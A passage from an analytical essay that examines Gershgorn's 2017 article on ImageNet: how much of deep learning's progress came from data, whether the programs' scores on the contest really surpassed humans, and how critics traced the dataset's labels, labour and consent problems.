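ResNet50 belongs to the same family as the 2015 winner, and none of its improvement on AlexNet is attributed to data because the training set had not grown. ViT-e is a much larger, later network that learned from far more pictures. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) summarises the full results as 25–70% for algorithms, 30–55% for computing and 10–30% for data. The range for data excludes comparisons in which the dataset stayed the same size, which are the ones that resemble the contest.

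The percentages are rough. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that the effect of data is especially hard to estimate from so few programs, and they had to add assumptions about plausible values to get a stable estimate. The share they assign to algorithms includes any improvement over time that data and computing power don't explain. The analysis also starts with AlexNet, so it can't measure how much ImageNet contributed to AlexNet itself, the contribution that matters most to Gershgorn's story.

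In 2022 Karpathy isolated the effect of better algorithms by applying modern techniques to a network that LeCun had built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. Its error rate fell by more than half, with no extra data or computing.

Ho and colleagues applied a similar analysis to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months, but that growth in computing contributed even more. This doesn't settle whether new datasets or new methods matter more, partly because the usual measurements don't separate the two. The computing used to train a language model is roughly proportional to its size multiplied by the amount of text, so growth in computing already includes growth in data. And since the study's formula accounts for the amount of text but not its quality, a better-chosen collection of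 the same size would count as an improvement in algorithms.

### The influence of a small dataset

In *How small is big enough?*, Souza, Geuna and Rodríguez (2025) studied what researchers did with CIFAR-10, the small dataset on which Krizhevsky first developed his code. They interviewed seven people, collected 295 survey answers from researchers who had mentioned the CIFAR datasets in their papers, and analysed citations to 28,393 papers.

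The interviews suggest that small datasets also contributed to the breakthrough. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, said that work on CIFAR-10 had uncovered ways of training deeper networks that Krizhevsky could then apply to ImageNet. Rob Fergus doubted that AlexNet would have come about without CIFAR-10. Researchers could try an idea on it quickly and move to ImageNet if it worked. This is plausible, and it complicates the simple rule that bigger datasets are better. However, Fergus had helped to create CIFAR-10, and the study's interviewers were unable to speak to Krizhevsky or Hinton.

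In the survey, 76% of respondents rated CIFAR-10 as very or extremely important to the development of deep learning. Fewer than one in ten of the people contacted replied, and people who have used a dataset are likely to think well of it.

The citation analysis compared papers that mentioned different datasets, adjusting for factors such as the number of authors and the year. Among papers from 2010 to 2014, those that named only CIFAR-10 received about 102% more scientific citations than papers using other similar datasets, and those that named ImageNet received about 81% more. From 2015, ImageNet papers kept an advantage of about 47%, while CIFAR-10 papers no longer had a clear one, although their advantage lasted longer in patents.

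Citations measure attention, and a paper can attract attention for many reasons besides its dataset. Talented teams may have preferred CIFAR-10 in the early years, and their papers would then have done well with any dataset. To keep the comparison stable, Souza and colleagues also removed 23 papers with exceptionally many citations, including the one that introduced ResNet. This is statistically reasonable, but it excludes the breakthroughs that a history of deep learning most needs to explain. They call their study "primarily descriptive" and don't claim to have shown cause and effect. They also disclose that the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, after which CIFAR-10 is named, helped to fund the work.

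### Did the programs surpass people?

Gershgorn wrote that the winning programs had surpassed human abilities. The human top-5 error of 5.1% comes from one person, Karpathy, who had practised on the validation pictures and worked with a screen that showed 13 example photographs for each category. Russakovsky and colleagues tested a second person, whose error was 12.0%, and gave 2.4% as an optimistic estimate of the error people could achieve. The 2017 winner's error of 2.25% is far lower than either person's but only slightly lower than the optimistic estimate.

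*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported the first published result below 5.1%. *Introduction to Computer Vision* credits ResNet with this, but ResNet came some months later. The 2015 paper cautions that its result "does not indicate that machine vision outperforms human vision" in general. Besides errors made because people didn't know a class was an option, many human errors came from confusing similar categories, such as breeds of dog.

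Faulty labels further complicate the comparison, since by one estimate over 6% of those in the validation set are wrong. If the test labels are about as bad, a program with an error of 2.25% must have included the wrong label among its five guesses for most of the mislabelled pictures, perhaps by listing every plausible object or by picking up the labellers' habits. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found that programs owe part of their accuracy to features peculiar to ImageNet that people don't notice, and that ordinary people, on average, couldn't tell the best programs' answers from ImageNet's labels. Once programs reach that level, a higher score may mean closer agreement with the labels rather than better recognition.

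A fairer test accepts any correct label for a picture. Using such a test, Shankar and colleagues found in 2020 that the best person they tested still beat the programs, which suggests that Gershgorn's remark was premature. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) repeated the comparison on the same 1,000 pictures with newer programs and corrected labels. The programs had overtaken the best person, who scored 97.4% across all the categories. The best person was still slightly ahead on objects, with 99.0%, but scored only 95.4% on animals and other organisms.

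The programs also did less well on new photographs. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets of 10,000 pictures each, following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. Top-1 accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, apparently because the new pictures were slightly harder. Programs that had done better on the old pictures generally did better on the new ones too, so the progress during the contest years was real, but the scores overstated how reliably the programs would recognise things in other pictures.

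## How later writers and critics of ImageNet used the article

Since 2017, writers have used Gershgorn's article as a source for facts about ImageNet, quotations from Li, and the story that ImageNet set off the AI boom. Scholars who criticise ImageNet also cite the article, and one group of them analysed it alongside the ImageNet team's papers and talks.

### Facts and quotations

Wikipedia's entry on ImageNet cites the article five times, with an access date of 26 July 2017, the day it was published. The editors rely on it mostly for the project's origins and its partnership with PASCAL VOC, and not always carefully. They date Li's meeting with Fellbaum to 2007, although the passage from Gershgorn quoted in their footnote gives 2006. They also cite the article, along with other references, after stating that 49,000 workers from 167 countries sorted the images. Neither number is in the article,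 so both must come from the other references.

Hwang's *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) cites Gershgorn for the claim that ImageNet has 14 million images in 20,000 categories. Those figures are right for the full collection, but Gershgorn gives 13 million images and counts only the 5,247 categories of the first release. The mismatch does little harm, but it suggests that some writers cite the article as a general reference on ImageNet, even for facts they didn't take from it.

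Quotations are stronger evidence of borrowing. The newsletter Turing Post reprints Li's remarks about discovering Mechanical Turk, including her description of it as "a tool that could scale". History of Data Science's *ImageNet a pioneering vision for computers* quotes her comment on the "paradigm shift" in ImageNet's thinking. Holloway's *Data Is the New Oil*, a chapter of an online book, repeats her statement that the team wanted to do something "completely historically unprecedented". It also includes a slightly reworded version of Gershgorn's explanation of whom she meant by "we".

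The sentences around these quotations tend to make stronger claims than Gershgorn's. History of Data Science presents Li's impression of her colleagues as a fact about the whole field, that "most AI researchers thought algorithms were more important than the data itself". According to the Holloway chapter, she realised that better algorithms "would not come without that data". This claim about how people invent algorithms goes beyond her worry about unrepresentative data, and it is doubtful, since Krizhevsky first developed AlexNet's code on the small CIFAR-10 collection.

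### How the causal story hardened

Gershgorn was reporting an opinion when he wrote that "many see" ImageNet as the catalyst for the AI boom. The University of Illinois summary copied that sentence word for word. Deep Dojo's *The Story Behind ImageNet*, a short web page of mostly extracts from the article, kept the "if" in his sentence about the 2012 results but introduced the sentence with "Within three years, everything would change."

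The qualifications are weaker in some academic work. In *Large image datasets* (2020), a critical audit of ImageNet, Prabhu and Birhane write that the dataset's emergence "is widely considered a pivotal moment" in the deep learning revolution. For this they cite only Gershgorn's article, which doesn't contain the phrase and whose five interviewees all had a stake in ImageNet or its contest. A few lines later they drop "widely considered" and state that the dataset's "vastness" allowed AlexNet to bring about the rebirth of convolutional networks. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) repeats much of the passage but puts "pivotal moment" in quotation marks, so a reader could easily take the words for an authority's judgment.

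Hwang quotes Zeiler's statement that the 2012 contest "triggered the big explosion of AI today", but attributes it only to "one researcher" and omits both Zeiler's stake in the contest and his remark about speech recognition. Hwang's subject is computer chips, and he argues that even if the data had been available earlier, neural networks could not have reached their present performance without enough computing power. The quotation suits his argument because it doesn't give the credit to data.

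Critics of ImageNet have their own reason to accept the story, since there would be less point in criticising the dataset if it had mattered less. Prabhu and Birhane concede that an audit might seem redundant a decade after ImageNet's creation, and justify theirs by the dataset's continuing influence. The agreement between ImageNet's admirers and critics is therefore weaker evidence for the story than it looks, because neither group had much reason to test it.

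### A critical reading of the article

*On the genealogy of machine learning datasets* (Denton, Hanna and colleagues, *Big Data & Society*, 2021) gives the article more attention than any other scholarly work. It examines how a dataset came to have its contents, whereas many studies of bias examine the contents themselves, for example by counting how often different groups of people appear. Denton's team calls this method genealogy, a term from the philosopher Michel Foucault for tracing how a practice that now seems natural arose from particular circumstances, including the money, tools and institutions of the time. Researchers who download ImageNet can easily forget that somebody chose its categories, its pictures and the people who checked them.

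To recover those choices, the team read 15 texts closely and asked what their authors took for granted. Ten are by or about Li and other creators of ImageNet, and five are later works by others. Gershgorn's article is the only news report. The team found three recurring themes: the accumulation of ever more data, the assumption that a computer can construct the meaning of images, and the invisibility of some of the labour.

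Denton and colleagues interpret the texts without counting how often each theme occurs, and another reader might have picked different passages. They also left out texts by the labellers, mainly because few exist, so most of their evidence about the labellers comes from the people who hired them.

They use Gershgorn's article both as a record of events and as a text to analyse, and these uses are in tension. They report as fact that the only merit reviewers saw in Li's grant proposals was that she was a woman, whereas Gershgorn attributes this to Li. They also cite him as an example of the claim that ImageNet "irreversibly altered the direction of the field". They are more careful than Hwang about 2012, noting that deep learning had already achieved breakthroughs in speech recognition and other areas.

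They take only a few details and short phrases from Gershgorn, but the rest of his article bears on all three themes.

Denton and colleagues describe a belief that more data will always make programs more accurate, which encourages researchers to collect data as an end in itself. Gershgorn's claim about bigger data is a near-perfect example of this belief, though they don't quote it. He also plays on the saying that data is the new oil, a metaphor that Denton and colleagues connect with treating the web as a natural resource to extract.

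In Gershgorn's example of five and 500 cat pictures, variety comes from adding pictures, though Li's worry about data that didn't reflect the real world seems to point the other way. The team criticises the same reasoning in debates about fairness, where researchers often collect more pictures of a group when a program fails for that group. The team thinks this favours companies that already hold huge stores of data. Their description of the belief is fair, but calling it an "ideological formation" doesn't settle whether it is true, and the experiments by Sun's team gave researchers an ordinary reason to want more data.

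Denton and colleagues also disagree with Li's closing remark to Gershgorn about how far attitudes had changed. Four years later, they wrote that algorithms still got most of the attention, reviewers undervalued papers about datasets, and textbooks barely explained how to make them. If they are right, ImageNet increased researchers' demand for data more than their respect for the people who produce it.

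**Computing meaning.** The second assumption is that every picture has a correct name that anyone can recognize. The critics' example from the article is Li's ambition to "map out the entire world of objects". Gershgorn shares the assumption. He treats pictures that people disagree about as difficult cases that need more votes, and he says the ImageNet team's statistical models helped ensure that the dataset "only included correct images". He also lists love among the categories without asking what a photograph of it would show.

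Gershgorn warns that programs don't understand what they see, but he blames the programs and never questions the labels. That is reasonable for most pictures of cats. Criticism of the labels is much stronger for words such as "friend" or "loser", because a photograph can't establish whether they apply to a person. Denton and colleagues also simplify when they say that a majority rule resolved disagreements, since the 2009 procedure required more votes for categories that people found hard to tell apart.

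The theme of hidden labour fits the article only in part. Gershgorn makes Mechanical Turk the turning point of his story and says its workers did small tasks "for pennies", so he hardly conceals the labour. But the workers appear as "hordes", as possible cheats and, in Li's words, as a tool. He names the researchers but none of the many people who did the checking, and he tells the reader nothing about them as individuals. The "thankless work" at the end of the article seems to be the researchers' own.

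### Pay and consent

Other writers took up questions that the article leaves out, including what the labellers earned. According to Denton and colleagues, ImageNet's creators never disclosed the pay, the countries most of the workers came from, or any demographic details. Li had raised the issue herself in her 2010 slides, where she asked whether the project was "exploiting chained prisoners" next to a cartoon of a convict with a ball and chain. She answered with figures from Panos Ipeirotis, a business school professor, who had found that most workers used the site to supplement a full-time job and that most made less than $100 a week. These figures don't establish that the rate was fair.

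The machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the workers who labelled ImageNet "the AI revolution's unsung heroes". ImageNet's creators also praised them this way, but Denton and colleagues are sceptical of such praise because the work remained anonymous and the workers had no say in the dataset's design. Prabhu and Birhane write that labelling through crowdsourcing platforms often exploits underpaid people.

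Gershgorn also doesn't ask whose photographs these were. The team had gathered them from image search engines without asking the people in them. Prabhu and Birhane list six large collections, including ImageNet, 80 Million Tiny Images and Google's JFT-300M, and report that none of the images in them were obtained with consent. They identified some of the people in ImageNet, mostly women, by running the pictures through a reverse image search. Some of the pictures showed women on beaches who evidently didn't know they were being photographed. The audit also found racist slurs among the labels in 80 Million Tiny Images, and its creators withdrew the dataset after the press covered the audit.

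Prabhu and Birhane point out that a Creative Commons licence, under which many people share photographs online, deals with copyright and not with privacy, and the person who grants it is often not the person in the picture. Gershgorn presents free access as one of ImageNet's founding principles, and it did benefit researchers. The critics complain that the project's success led the field to treat pictures of strangers as free raw material.

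### The categories of people

In *Excavating AI*, Crawford and Paglen (2019) cite Gershgorn for Li's phrase about mapping the world of objects, then show that ImageNet mapped people too. Its categories came from WordNet, which includes thousands of words for people, and the ImageNet team attached photographs to them. Crawford and Paglen counted 2,833 categories under "person". Many were harmless, such as "Boy Scout" and "hairdresser", but others were insults or judgements of character. A child in sunglasses had the label "failure", and a young woman lying on a beach towel had the label "kleptomaniac". Assistant and associate professors had separate categories, although a person's face doesn't show their academic rank.

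To show what a program would learn from such labels, Crawford and Paglen trained a network only on ImageNet's person categories and put it online as ImageNet Roulette. The program looked for a face in a visitor's photograph, then printed the category it scored as most likely. The project showed that a program could learn the labels and apply them to strangers. It didn't show that ordinary ImageNet programs insulted people, because Crawford and Paglen had deliberately left out all the other categories. They compare the idea behind labeling people this way to physiognomy, the discredited belief that a person's character is visible in the face.

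Crawford and Paglen also repeat Gershgorn's accuracy figures for the contest and say that its data excluded the "person" category. This is nearly right, but Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, found three kinds of people among the contest's thousand categories: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. The insulting labels were in the full collection, not the contest data, so the scores in Gershgorn's article didn't depend on them.

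### What the ImageNet team changed

In January 2019, some months before *Excavating AI* appeared, 1.2 million pictures of people became unavailable on ImageNet's website. Denton and colleagues write that the team removed about half of its images of people five days after the release of ImageNet Roulette. The January date suggests that the change had begun before the public criticism, though their account makes it look like a response to the app.

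The team then reviewed the person categories in two steps. According to Luccioni and Crawford, it asked 12 graduate students to flag any that were offensive or sensitive. It also had online workers help to judge "imageability", or how readily a word calls up a picture, which removed terms such as "monolingual". The results were:

| Person categories | Number |
|---|---|
| In the original collection | 2,832 |
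| Judged potentially offensive | 1,593 |
| Judged insufficiently visual | 1,081 |
| Kept | 158 |

The new version of ImageNet, released in 2021, had 13.2 million images, about a million fewer than before. That year the team also blurred faces in the pictures from the ImageNet challenge. Amazon's face detection software searched all 1,431,093 pictures, and people checked the results. They found 562,626 faces, in 17% of the pictures. Blurring them made recognition programs only slightly less accurate.

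Luccioni and Crawford consider the revision important but inadequate. They found 25,593 pictures from the deleted categories still in the collection under other labels. The category "rapper" contained only Black men, and "sleeper" included people photographed while asleep on trains or in parks. The category "stranger" also remained, although whether someone is a stranger depends on who is looking. They conclude that no amount of filtering can fix a system that assigns identities to people from their appearance.

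They also found that only one of 65 image recognition models in a popular online library had used the revised version, although 20 dated from after its release. Most of the others had used the 2011 collection or companies' own copies of it. Crawford was assessing the response to her own earlier criticism, and one library is a limited sample, but these counts don't depend on her opinion of the revision. Deleting categories from the official website evidently did little to change what researchers trained on.

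Most of this criticism came after Gershgorn's article and is about the dataset. None of these critics says he got the story wrong, and several rely on his account. It would be unfair to expect a news article about a contest to anticipate an audit of categories that the contest barely used. But Gershgorn could have said more about the labellers' pay than "pennies", because Li had raised the question of exploitation in her slides seven years earlier.
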